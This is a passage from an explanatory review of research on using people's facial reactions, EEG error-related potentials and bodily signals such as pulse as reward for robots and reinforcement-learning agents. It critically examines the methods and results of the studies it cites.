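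Gestures raise the same issue because they can be commands or reactions. A person may raise a palm to tell a robot to stop, or throw up her hands because it broke a plate. Designers can collect as many labelled examples of a command as they need by asking people to perform it, and people will usually repeat a command that the robot misses. Designers can't collect reactions on cue, so the labels have to come from whatever caused them, and people won't repeat a reaction because the camera missed it. A single system can also use both commands and reactions. Robots have learned which movement a person is requesting with a hand gesture, using the person's brain response to the robot's choice as the reward.

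Reactions are harder to distinguish from deliberate feedback in speech. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, used a language model to sort what people said to a robot arm. If someone explained that the robot had put the nuts in the wrong box, the system treated this as an error report. It treated "you missed it" as a reaction, because the words alone did not establish that an error had occurred. The system thus sorted speech by how much information the words contained, not by what the speaker intended, and a person who says "you missed it" may well want the robot to try again.

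Ordinary actions can be informative too. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who led the REACT study, gives the example of a person who moves aside an object that a robot has just handed them. People do this for their own purposes, as they do when they click on a link, but it still indicates that they did not need the object. Her group's framework for combining implicit and explicit feedback began with such actions, in a pizza-making task where people could also press buttons for "good job" and "bad job", and the group planned to add facial expressions and gestures later.

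### Predicting which teammate a player prefers

Candon first planned to work with implicit feedback alone. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 194 people played two online games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled teammate while their webcams filmed them. In one game the teammate helped before it had shot all its own enemies, and in the other it helped only after it had finished. The late help was preferred by 116 players and the early help by 50, while 28 had no preference. OpenFace measured gaze, head movement and facial action units. For each player, the study tested whether classifiers trained on the other 193 could predict that player's answer.

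Candon and colleagues scored the predictions with the F1 score, averaged over the three possible answers. F1 combines the share of a classifier's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases that it finds. Always guessing "late" scores 0.25, and guessing in proportion to the real answers scores 0.33. Classifiers that used the players' answers to a survey about each game scored 0.50 to 0.52. Adding the nonverbal data raised three of the four types of classifier to between 0.54 and 0.56 but lowered the fourth from 0.50 to 0.47. The best result, 0.60, also used information about what happened in the game.

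The gain from nonverbal data is less certain than it appears, because each score is the best result from several encodings of the input. The survey had four encodings and the nonverbal data had twenty, so the combined input had up to 80 chances of a high score, while the survey alone had four. Picking the best of so many on the same 194 people could account for part of a gain of a few hundredths. The survey also asked players how much they liked the teammate's behaviour, which is close to what the classifiers had to predict. In the interview, Candon recalls predicting preferences fairly well from faces, gaze and head orientation alone, but all the published scores include the survey.

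Candon also describes a player who looked confused and upset just after an alien hit her spaceship and she lost a life for the first time. Her teammate had done nothing wrong, but an agent that took her facial expression as reward would have punished whatever the teammate was doing at that moment. Cases like this led Candon to give up on using implicit feedback alone.

### Detecting a robot's mistakes

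Detecting errors is easier than predicting preferences, because the researchers can decide when the robot fails. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people taught a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta by guiding it with their hands. The arm then placed one box correctly and, as programmed, dropped the next. On average, people's faces began to change half a second after the drop and took about 12 seconds to return to normal. Of the 17 action units, all but the brow lowerer, the main movement in a frown, differed in intensity between these reactions and the rest of the recording.

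Stiber and colleagues excluded two participants who did not visibly react to the drop and two who reacted strongly even to normal movements, then trained their detector on the remaining 19. A small neural network classified the face three times a second as reacting to an error or not, and weighted each result by its confidence. The detector reported an error when 11 consecutive weighted results added up to at least 6. Reaching that total takes at least two seconds, which filters out twitches but delays detection.

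When tested on people left out of training, the detector caught the drop for everyone who had visibly reacted, typically after about three seconds, but missed it for the two people who had not. It also raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. Since each trial contained one real error, about three in eight alarms were false. Five new participants then each watched the arm make three mistakes in a sorting task, mostly of kinds absent from the training data. The detector missed about a quarter of these mistakes, and its typical delay rose to six seconds.

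All the false alarms came from reactions to something else the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. Some people reacted with relief when the robot succeeded after an earlier mistake. The detector registers that a face has changed a lot from its usual state, but it can't distinguish a pleased reaction from a displeased one. Using it as a stop signal would cause some needless pauses, but using it as a negative reward would do more harm, because it would sometimes punish the robot for a correct action.

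*Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, December 2025) used a different sensor, a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below. Software reconstructed the whole face and the head's rotation from these images. Participants wore the neckband while watching 30 short videos, of which ten showed a robot failing, ten showed a person failing and ten showed no failure. The procedure followed that of an earlier dataset of bystander reactions by Bremers and colleagues. The researchers analysed data from 25 of the 30 participants.

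The best detector using the neckband was right 65.8% of the time on people whose reactions were not in the training data, and the best one using OpenFace and an ordinary webcam was right 60.6% of the time. About 58% of the recorded frames were neutral, so a program that always predicted "no failure" would be nearly as accurate as the webcam detector. The neckband also needed about five minutes of calibration with each wearer, including the people counted as unseen in this test.

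Accuracy rose to 84.7% when Parreira and colleagues trained the detector on 5% of a participant's own data and tested it on the rest. They selected the 5% at random, so moments from the same video could end up in both the training and test data. Everything after the failure in a video also counted as a reaction to it. The detector could therefore score well by recognising how a person held her head during a particular video. A fairer test would use her reactions to videos that were not used in training.

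Unlike these detectors, the 2025 system by Stiber and colleagues affected what a robot did, and it dealt with ambiguous reactions by asking about them. If a person's face or words suggested a mistake while the robot arm was moving or within three seconds of it moving, the arm paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" The system relied on the person's explicit answer, not the initial reaction, to decide whether there had been an error. If the person said nothing was wrong, the system temporarily became less sensitive to their facial expressions.

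Fourteen people used this system in an assembly task and a packing task, and another 14 used a version that relied entirely on spoken error reports. Stiber and colleagues found that the system that used reactions detected errors faster and that people liked it better as a teammate. The speed comparison somewhat favours that system, because they measured the time until it first detected a possible error, before the person had confirmed it. The robot responded to reactions as they happened but did not learn a better policy from them. It apologised and carried out a pre-programmed recovery, and a confirmed mistake did not change how it would grasp the next object.

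## Error-related brain potentials as reward

Two people showed no reaction that a camera could detect when the robot arm dropped a box of pasta. Scalp electrodes can sometimes pick up a response even when the face doesn't move. In roughly the first half second after a mistake, the voltage over the top of the head rises and falls differently than it does after a correct action. This difference is called the error-related potential (ErrP). A facial reaction can take 12 seconds to fade, and by then a robot may have taken several actions. But an ErrP follows the mistake so closely that a program can assign it to one action, if the action's start time is known.

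### Types of error and the average waveform

Researchers name ErrPs after the situations that cause them. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review by Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), lists seven types. Four are enough to follow the experiments below. The last column gives the peaks one experiment found for each type.

| Type | Who makes the mistake | Example | Peaks |
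|---|---|---|---|
| Response | The person | Pressing the wrong key in a fast reaction task | Negative at 80 ms, positive at 200–500 ms after the key press |
| Feedback | The person, who finds out afterwards | Misjudging an interval of one second | Negative at 230–330 ms after the feedback |
| Interaction | A machine that the person is controlling | A cursor moves left after a command to move right | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 250, positive at 320, negative at 450 |
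| Observation | Someone or something the person is watching | A cursor moves away from its target | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 260, positive at 330 |

Interaction and observation errors are the most direct source of reward because they concern something the machine did. Feedback errors can also be useful if the machine contributed to the person's mistake. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a guessing game by Ehrlich and Cheng in which a robot secretly chose one of three objects and looked around, and a person guessed its choice from its gaze. An ErrP after a wrong guess gave the robot a reward of −1. The robot learned to look around in ways that made its choice easier to guess, and within 10 to 40 rounds the 13 participants improved from chance level to guessing correctly 70 to 90% of the time.

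The peaks in the table are examples, and other experiments found different ones. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues looked for a set of peaks that would define each type of ErrP but did not find one. The number and timing of the peaks vary even between similar tasks. For instance, people who watched a robot arm instead of a cursor showed only a positive peak at 300 ms and a negative one at 400 ms.

To obtain such a waveform, researchers record the responses to many correct and incorrect actions and line them up at the moment each action started. They average the two groups separately and subtract one from the other:

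d(t) = (average voltage at time t after errors) − (average voltage at time t after correct actions).

Averaging is necessary because unrelated brain activity hides the ErrP in a single recording. If the ErrP measures 5 microvolts and the unrelated activity varies by about 20, averaging over 100 errors reduces that variation to 20/√100 = 2 microvolts, and the ErrP stands out. The subtraction then removes activity that follows every action, right or wrong, such as the response to seeing something move.

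Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues warn against treating every peak in the difference between brain responses to errors and to correct actions as a sign of error processing. Errors were also rarer than correct actions in most experiments, so part of the difference may reflect surprise. An averaged response can look clear even if many individual errors produced no response. If the brain sometimes produces no distinguishable ErrP, no classifier can detect every error.

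### Decoding a single response

A robot can't repeat the same mistake a hundred times before it learns, so the decoder has to classify each response separately. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues did this with fairly simple methods in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015). They placed 16 electrodes over the front, middle and upper back of the head and measured the voltage at each one 256 times a second. A filter kept only the activity between 1 and 10 cycles per second, the range of the ErrP's slow waves. They also subtracted the average of all electrodes from each electrode's signal to remove disturbances that reached the whole head.

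The researchers then reduced the recording to 64 measurements a second and kept only the signal from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the device began to move. Eight electrodes with 39 measurements each gave 312 numbers per response. Calibration supplied only about 350 actions, roughly 70 of them errors, so a classifier using all 312 numbers could easily have fitted noise in the recording. They used principal component analysis to remove correlations between the numbers, then kept only the components that best separated errors from correct actions, 36 on average.

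The classifier, a linear discriminant, multiplies each of these components by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Training chooses the weights so that the scores for errors and correct actions lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. The reward is −1 if the score falls on the error side and +1 otherwise, so it is positive whenever the decoder fails to find an ErrP, including when the person wasn't paying attention.

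Other researchers replaced the linear discriminant with support vector machines or neural networks. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that neural networks raised accuracy only slightly and conclude that the main limit is how reliably the brain produces a measurable response, not the choice of classifier.

### Teaching a cursor and two robot arms

Iturrate's group first tried to train a robot from error-related potentials in 2010, with two participants who watched a virtual arm reach for one of five positions. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, the reward was −1 for a large error, −0.5 for a small one and +1 when the decoder found no error. The decoder, trained on responses to an arm whose target was the middle position, became less accurate when the participants chose their own targets. The arm still learned the right target in 92% of runs with one participant and about 75%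 with the other.

The 2015 study was much larger, with twelve able-bodied volunteers taking part in three experiments on different days. In the first, a cursor moved left or right along a row of nine squares towards a target at one end. In the second, a simulated robot arm moved up, down, left or right among 13 positions. In the third, a real robot arm two metres away pointed at the same 13 positions, spaced 15 centimetres apart on a transparent panel. The volunteers knew the target, but the device had no information about it.

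During calibration, the device moved away from the target in 20% of its actions, and the decoder learned from the volunteer's brain responses. The device then started again with no information about the target's location and made 100 moves while the volunteer watched. The target stayed the same throughout, and whenever the device reached it, the program moved the device to a random position at least two steps away.

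The program learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return for each action a in each state s. After every move it adjusted one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 [r + 0.4 max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the decoded reward, s′ is the new position, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Say the target is at the right-hand end and all estimates are zero. The cursor moves right from the fifth square, the decoder finds no ErrP, and the estimate for "right" rises to 0.1. On another visit the cursor moves left from the same square, the decoder finds an ErrP, and the estimate for "left" falls to −0.1. Later the cursor moves right again, but this time the decoder wrongly reports an error. If the best estimate in the sixth square is 0.1 by then, the estimate for "right" in the fifth becomes

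0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1) = −0.006.

A single false alarm has cancelled the earlier progress, but "right" still has the higher estimate, so the cursor will usually go right the next time. The low discount factor of 0.4 suits this reward because the volunteer's response already shows whether each move went in the correct direction, so the program can give later rewards little weight.

#### What the devices learned

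The decoder was right 73.8% of the time with the cursor, 72.5% with the simulated arm and 74.3% with the real one. This was better than guessing could plausibly achieve for all but one volunteer in the second experiment. Overall accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. A decoder that always reported "no error" would have been right 80% of the time during calibration, but it would have rewarded every move equally, so the devices could not have learned where the target was.

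The devices learned to reach the target. In 100 moves, the cursor reached it 12.4 times on average, the simulated arm 12.5 times and the real arm 12.8 times, compared with about 2.3 times expected from random moves. The number of correctly learned actions was above chance after 10 moves for the cursor and 15 for the arms. By the end, the cursor needed 1.19 times as many moves as the shortest route, while the arms needed about twice as many. Part of this excess was deliberate, because the program always chose at least one move in five at random in order to explore.

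Decoding accuracy also stayed about the same during a run, although the devices made many mistakes at the start and few at the end. This stability matters for any system that learns from ErrPs, because people get used to a robot that keeps failing and might stop paying attention to one that rarely fails.

Iturrate and colleagues calibrated the decoder for the arms with targets at the top and bottom only, then tested it with targets at the far left and right as well. The simulated arm reached these new targets 14.4 times per run and the real arm 12.5 times, not significantly different from the counts for the calibration targets. The decoder therefore transferred to new targets, but the arm still had to learn a policy for each one, starting from random moves while a volunteer watched.

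#### Could the decoder have been reading eye movements?

Eyes produce strong electrical signals that reach electrodes on the scalp, and people follow a moving cursor with their eyes. If the target were always on the right, every error would be a movement to the left, and a decoder could score well by detecting leftward glances. Iturrate and colleagues asked the volunteers to save blinks and eye movements for rest periods, and they used targets on opposite sides during calibration so that each direction was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. The new targets were a further test, because a decoder that had learned only to recognize someone following an upward or downward movement should have failed when the target was on the left.

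They also tested directly whether the decoder could tell directions apart. Using only correct actions or only errors, they applied the same type of classifier to the same signal components to distinguish left from right, up from left and so on. Accuracy was 52.2%, 50.1% and 49.5% in the three experiments, no better than chance. Together, these tests make it unlikely that the decoder relied on gaze direction. They would not detect an eye response that follows errors in every direction, such as a blink of surprise, though the volunteers were trying not to blink.

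#### How implicit the feedback was

The volunteers were told to judge whether each move was right or wrong. They produced the ErrPs involuntarily, but they were evaluating the device deliberately rather than happening to notice its mistakes while doing something else. This took effort. A separate group of nine people rated the workload of the three tasks at 28, 42 and 47 on a standard questionnaire, and found watching the real arm considerably more demanding than watching the cursor. Using ErrPs meant that people in this experiment didn't have to press keys to give feedback, but they still had to supervise the device.

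People with paralysis are the intended users of such devices but have rarely taken part in the learning experiments. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe one exception, a study by Roset and colleagues that used ErrPs to train a program to recognise from brain activity whether a person was trying to open or close a hand. The ErrP decoder was right 68.8% of the time for the healthy participant and 64.2% for the other, who had a spinal cord injury. Over four sessions, the accuracy of the hand-movement program rose from chance to nearly these levels.

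### Learning what a gesture means

The volunteers in the reaching experiments could only watch. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), people used hand gestures to command a robot arm, which had to learn what each gesture meant. The arm could move left, right or forward. A sensor described the person's hand with four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how tightly the hand was closed. If the arm made a movement the person hadn't intended, the person's brain was likely to produce an interaction ErrP.

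Each attempt consisted of a single action, so the program did not need to estimate future rewards. It used a contextual bandit, a method that learns which action pays best in which circumstances. For a gesture with measurements x, it chose the action with the highest value of

θₐ · x + cₐ,

where θₐ · x is the reward it expected from action a and cₐ is larger the less certain that estimate was. The second term makes the program try actions it knows little about.

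The decoder checked for an ErrP in two overlapping time windows, one starting 0.1 seconds before the arm moved and the other as it began to move. The reward was 0 if the decoder found an ErrP in either window and 1 if it found none. Using two windows makes the decoder less likely to miss a mistake but more likely to raise a false alarm. This is a good trade given how the program learns, because a false alarm only withholds a reward, while a missed mistake gives the program a full reward for the wrong action and makes it more likely to repeat it.

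Kim and colleagues also saved calibration time by training the decoder on observation errors, which people see while watching a pre-programmed robot. These are easier to collect than interaction errors, which occur when people make a gesture before every action and which the decoder then had to detect. Seven people used a simulated arm. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions, was 91%, and 89% of the arm's 90 actions matched the gesture. The arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

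Nine other sessions used a real arm, and the researchers discarded two of them because of a loose cable and a slipped cap. In the remaining seven, people chose their gestures freely. Balanced accuracy was 90%, and 92% of the arm's 60 actions per session were right. The balanced accuracy is less reliable than it looks because the arm performed well and made only 34 mistakes across all seven people, which gave the decoder few errors to detect. The decoder found only three of six mistakes for one person and four of seven for another.

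The arm also succeeded partly because, before each session, its program was trained on three examples of every gesture, performed by another person, with perfect simulated feedback. Kim and colleagues tested one participant without this preparation and found that learning was still stable. In a follow-up study that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, the arm chose the wrong action in roughly 30% of attempts without preparation and 10% with it. ErrPs can therefore teach a robot the meaning of gestures without this preparation, but the 92% reflects how well they refine earlier training.

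### Learning after the observer has left

In the experiments described so far, a person watched every action the robot learned from. That is feasible for a hundred actions, but many reinforcement-learning programs need hundreds of thousands. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) had people watch for only 25 minutes and then let the robot continue learning alone.

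In their task, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal in a room with obstacles. The robot measured the distance to its surroundings in ten directions and could move forward or turn left or right. It received +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting something and −1 for any other step. It hardly ever reached the goal by chance, so it could not learn the task from this reward alone.

After about 20 minutes of calibration, the person watched the robot take an action every 1.5 seconds, or 1,000 actions in 25 minutes. As in TAMER, the robot learned to predict the person's evaluations, here decoded from EEG, and took the action with the highest predicted evaluation. It therefore improved while the person watched. The person then left, and the robot began ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's own reward. In 80% of the first episodes, the robot followed the policy it had learned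 from ErrPs. This share fell to zero over the first half of training, and by then the robot had reached the goal often enough to learn from the reward.

This design tolerates a poor decoder because the ErrPs only determine where the robot explores. When Akinola and colleagues simulated feedback that was right 60% of the time, the robot learned about as well as with a carefully designed reward that also measured its distance and direction to the goal. With real people, the method worked for five of seven participants, for whom the decoder was right 60 to 67% of the time. For the other two, the decoder was right 56 and 57% of the time, and the robot learned no useful policy. The published learning curves include only the five successful participants, so they show how the robot learns when decoding is accurate enough, which may not be the case for a new user.

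The task was also narrow. The goal never moved and the robot always started within the same 20 by 20 centimetre square, so it had to learn essentially one route of 17 to 19 steps. Akinola and colleagues explain that 1,000 noisy labels are too few to teach the robot to reach a goal that moves.

A similar attempt on harder tasks failed. In 2018 Luo and colleagues used ErrPs to train a function that predicts reward, so that it could replace the human observer. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, twelve people took part, three for each of four simulated bodies used as standard tests in robotics, including a running cheetah and a four-legged "ant". The decoder was right 70% of the time, more often than for any of Akinola's five successful participants. But for every person and every task, the agents earned less reward than agents trained on deliberate human judgements or on simulated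 ones. Luo and colleagues said that more data improved the results, but Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues could not establish how that comparison was made.

The tasks may have been too difficult for so little feedback. The role of the feedback also differed. In the navigation task, the true reward eventually corrected anything the robot had wrongly learned from the ErrPs. Luo's agents learned from the predicted reward without this correction, so any mistakes in it carried over into their behaviour.

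#### Labels from one game for another

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) points out a circularity in earlier work. Calibrating a decoder requires knowing which actions are errors, so researchers who calibrate it on the task the agent is supposed to learn must already know the solution. Xu and colleagues therefore calibrated the decoder on one simple computer game and applied it unchanged to another. Their three games involved moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and navigating a maze. Five people took part, and each game session lasted less than 15 minutes.

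In the simplest version, the agent loses reward whenever the decoder detects an ErrP during training, so someone would have to watch all of it. In the second version people do their watching before training starts. A search program plays the game many times, trying to win but also to visit varied situations, and people watch the first of these games while the decoder labels each move. From the labels, a second program estimates how good each action is in each state. It assumes that the observer favours actions with probability

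π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α],

where V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α determines how strongly the observer prefers better actions. For example, if two actions have Q values of 2 and 1 and α is 1, the observer would favour them with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Training raises the probability of moves that produced no ErrP and lowers that of moves that did. Because the model never requires an action to be certainly right or wrong, a few wrong labels distort it less.

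The program turns the Q values into an additional reward and multiplies it by

β = 3e^(−n/80),

where n is the number of games the agent has played. The weight is 3 at the start, 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. As in the navigation study, the ErrPs matter early on and the game's own reward decides the outcome. Xu and colleagues report that implicit feedback made training 2.25 times faster and that they could reduce the number of labels by 75.56%. With five people and three small games, this is evidence that a decoder can move between similar grid games. It does not show that a decoder calibrated on a game would work for a robot in a kitchen.

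Xu and colleagues also compared ErrPs with explicit feedback, a comparison on which Poole and Lee had found the evidence inconclusive. Online workers pressed one key for a correct move in the maze and another for a wrong one. Workers who responded to at least half of the moves identified only 74.1% of correct moves and 53.4% of wrong ones when a move came every 1.5 seconds. When a move came every 0.5 seconds, these figures fell to 56.4% and 21.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that ErrPs provide more accurate labels. But the key presses came from anonymous workers at home, while the ErrPs came from five volunteers in a laboratory, who were probably paying closer attention. A fair comparison would collect both kinds of feedback from the same people.

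### Robot arms trained on recorded EEG

In 2025 researchers at Korea University moved to a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, published in July, describes an arm that carries a red can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and a loaf of bread. Earlier systems had turned each response into a yes or no. Here the reward depends on the probability p that the decoder assigns to an ErrP:

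r = 1 − p.

An action that the decoder rates as 80% likely to be an error gets a reward of 0.2, and one rated 10% likely gets 0.9. The program adds this reward to those for succeeding and for avoiding collisions.

In the last third of training, the arm completed the task in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback, 54% with a hand-written dense reward, and none with only the sparse reward. The arm also took less direct paths with EEG feedback than with the dense reward. The researchers say this is expected, because people prefer an arm to keep its distance from obstacles even if the path is longer. But they measured path quality by deviation from an ideal path they had defined themselves, not by the 12 people's preferences.

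Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, followed in November with a slightly different formula:

r = r_env + α(0.5 − p).

Here r_env is the task's own sparse reward and α is the weight of the feedback. If the decoder is undecided, p is 0.5 and the feedback adds nothing. With α = 0.3, an 80% probability of an error costs the arm 0.09. Training lasted 250,000 steps, and the arm achieved the following results with different weights:

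| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no EEG) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The best weight, 0.3, raised the success rate from 22% to 37%. But the standard deviations are around 0.4, much larger than the difference between the averages, and the researchers report no significance test. Collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and hardly changed at 0.3, although Kim and colleagues conclude that small and moderate weights reduced them. They then used a weight of 0.3 with the decoders of all 12 participants, and nearly all of the decoders led to faster learning than the sparse reward did. This result is more convincing because it repeats across people, though it comes from the same dataset.

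None of the 12 people saw the arm, because both studies took their EEG from a public dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng had recorded years earlier with a different robot. In that experiment, as Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe it, a person pressed a key for left, right or up, and the robot turned its head either in that direction or in another. The July study and a related master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, state that the researchers replayed these recordings to the decoder during training. Live feedback would be impractical, because a person judging 250,000 steps at one every 1.5 seconds would need 104 hours for a single training run.

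Replaying recordings requires a rule for choosing which one the decoder receives after each movement of the arm. If the recordings follow one another in their original order, the reward is unrelated to what the arm has done and can't teach it the task. If the program picks the recording of an error whenever the arm does something wrong, it needs a definition of a wrong movement in advance. The information in the reward then comes from the researchers' definition, and the brain recordings only determine how much noise the decoder adds to it. Kim and colleagues write that the program streams the recordings in sequence and that the resulting evaluations are aligned in time with the arm's actions, but they do not explain how they matched a response to a turning head with a movement of the arm.

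Under the second reading, the experiments still show that a learning program can cope with rewards as noisy as those from a real ErrP decoder on a task with continuous movement and obstacles. Akinola and colleagues had used simulated feedback for the same purpose in their navigation task before they brought in people.

The recordings can't show that people would produce usable ErrPs while watching an arm at work. In the recordings, a head turns at a known moment and in a direction that is plainly right or wrong. An arm moves continuously, and an observer may only gradually realise that it is getting too close to a bottle, so the decoder would have no known moment at which to check for an ErrP. The arm also can't have learned anyone's preferred distance from the bottle, because the people in the dataset had never seen it pass one.

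## Heart rate, skin conductance and other bodily signals

As a robot arm drifts towards a bottle and the danger grows, an observer's pulse and sweating may change. These changes are too gradual to identify a single wrong movement, but they can indicate how tense the situation is.

### What the signals measure

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, the sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body to fight or flee. When a person senses a threat, the heart beats faster and its rhythm varies less, blood moves away from the hands and feet, and the sweat glands open (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018, *Visceral Machines*).

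Each sensor measures part of this response. An optical sensor on a fingertip measures the blood volume pulse, the small swelling of the vessels with every heartbeat. The heart rate is the rate of these swellings, and the pulse amplitude is their size, which shrinks when blood leaves the finger. Skin conductance is how easily a weak current passes between two electrodes on the skin, and it rises with sweat. Pupils widen with excitement and mental effort, but they react more strongly to light, so a change in screen brightness can hide the effect.

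All these signals measure arousal, which is how worked up a person is, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. Someone whose team has just scored and someone who has just avoided a car crash may both have a racing heart. *Affect-Sensitive Computing and Autism* (Welch, Lahiri and Sarkar, 2011) describes a study in which 14 teenagers, half of them autistic, listened to virtual characters who stood near or far and made more or less eye contact. A therapist rated how anxious and how engaged each teenager was. Signals from the heart, sweat glands, skin temperature and muscles changed significantly with both ratings. The evidence is weak, because the researchers computed 53 measures and accepted 90% confidence, so about five would pass by chance. But it gives no reason to think any of these signals is specific to one state.

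A designer therefore needs another source of information to tell whether arousal is good or bad. The designer can ask somebody who can judge the person's feelings, or choose a task in which arousal is nearly always a sign that something is wrong.

### A basketball hoop that adapted to the player

In *Online Affect Detection and Robot Behavior Adaptation*, Liu, Conn and colleagues (2008) asked a therapist to rate the emotions of six children with autism, aged 13 to 16. Welch and colleagues explain that an autistic child's face can be misleading, for instance when the child smiles while in mild pain, and that the child may find it hard to describe her own emotions. Using bodily signals avoids the need to read the child's face, and the therapist's ratings were meant to avoid relying on the child's own descriptions.

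The children first solved anagrams and played the computer game Pong. The researchers varied the difficulty to make the games more or less enjoyable, engaging or stressful. For each child, they then fitted a separate model that predicted the therapist's ratings from the child's body signals. According to Welch and colleagues, these predictions were right 82.9% of the time on average.

Next the children played basketball with a soft ball. The hoop was attached to a robot arm that moved it back and forth or up and down, as Vanderbilt University's *robots monitor emotional state of children* (2009) describes. The robot had three behaviours. In one session it chose among them at random and used each equally often. In the other it used the child's bodily signals to predict how much the child had liked each behaviour, and it learned to choose the behaviours with the highest predictions more often,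 so predicted liking served as its reward.

The robot's predictions were right 81.1% of the time. In the random session, five of the six children clearly liked some behaviours more than others, and their preferences differed, so the robot had something to learn about each child. The therapist rated liking higher in the adaptive session than in the random one, a difference significant at the 99.5% level. But her ratings had also trained the models, so the result shows that the robot increased the enjoyment she perceived, and the children might have judged it differently. Each model was also specific to one child, so a new child would first have to play the calibration games with a therapist watching.

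### A car trained on drivers' pulses

McDuff and Kapoor chose driving, where a stress response is usually a warning. Four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes while an optical sensor on one finger measured their pulse. In one recording, a driver turned sharply to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall, and the driver's pulse amplitude began to shrink before the collision. A reward that falls before a crash could help a learning program more than a penalty afterwards, because it arrives closer to the steering that caused the crash.

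The researchers scaled each driver's pulse amplitude to lie between 0 and 1, with low values meaning stress, and trained a neural network to predict it from the view ahead of the car. A program then learned to drive by Q-learning, and nobody's pulse was measured from that point on. Its reward was

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃,

where r is the task's reward, r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, and λ sets the balance between them. There were three tasks. In the first, r was the car's speed, in the second its distance from the start, and in the third a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. A collision brought −10 and ended the run.

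For example, the car might choose between driving fast and close to a wall, with r = 0.8 and r̃ = 0.3, and driving more slowly through open space, with r = 0.5 and r̃ = 0.7. With λ = 1 only the task counts, so the fast option is better. With λ = 0.25 the fast option scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425 and the slow one scores 0.65, so the car keeps away from the wall.

In all three tasks, cars trained on a suitable mixture of the two rewards learned faster than cars trained on only one. The best value of λ depended on the task, but 0.25 worked well, which gives the predicted pulse three times the weight of the task reward. With lower values, the cars avoided collisions by hardly moving. The predicted amplitude is positive even under stress, so a car collects some reward at every step as long as it doesn't crash.

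McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the pulse's weight over time by setting λ = 1 − 1/N in run number N. The first run used only the predicted pulse, the second weighted both rewards equally, and by the hundredth the pulse's weight was 1%. In the speed task, cars trained this way drove longer before crashing than cars trained with a constant λ of 0.25.

To test whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall, the researchers replaced its output with a reward calculated from the exact distance, and the car did worse in the speed task. They conclude that the network had learned more about risky driving than distance alone.

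It is less certain how much the network had learned about the drivers. The reported driving tests used one driver's network, the least accurate of the four, with a typical error of 0.19. McDuff and Kapoor compare this with random guessing, which had an error of 0.34, but that is a lenient standard. If the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. Part of the benefit could then have come from a steady bonus for not crashing. The distance test is some evidence against this, because the distance reward was also positive at every step and worked less well. The researchers also report similar results with the other drivers' networks.

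These drivers were reacting to their own driving, like the smiling drivers in the study by Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor. The network therefore learned which views tend to go with stress, but it did not learn what anyone thought of the program's driving.

### Blood oxygen in the brain

When part of the brain becomes more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to it. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures this change by shining near-infrared light through the skull and recording how much returns, since blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. The equipment is wearable and much cheaper than a brain scanner, but it reaches only the outer layer of the brain, and the blood-flow response lags brain activity by about 5 to 7 seconds.

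In June 2025, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues tested whether this signal reflects how well an agent is doing (*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*). They recorded it from the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, in 25 people aged 19 to 27. The three tasks were a simulated robot that fetches and places an object, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and the game Flappy Bird. People either watched an agent or controlled it themselves, and each person completed three or four of the six combinations of task and role. The agents they watched played nearly optimally at first but switched to poor actions with a probability of about 0.3.

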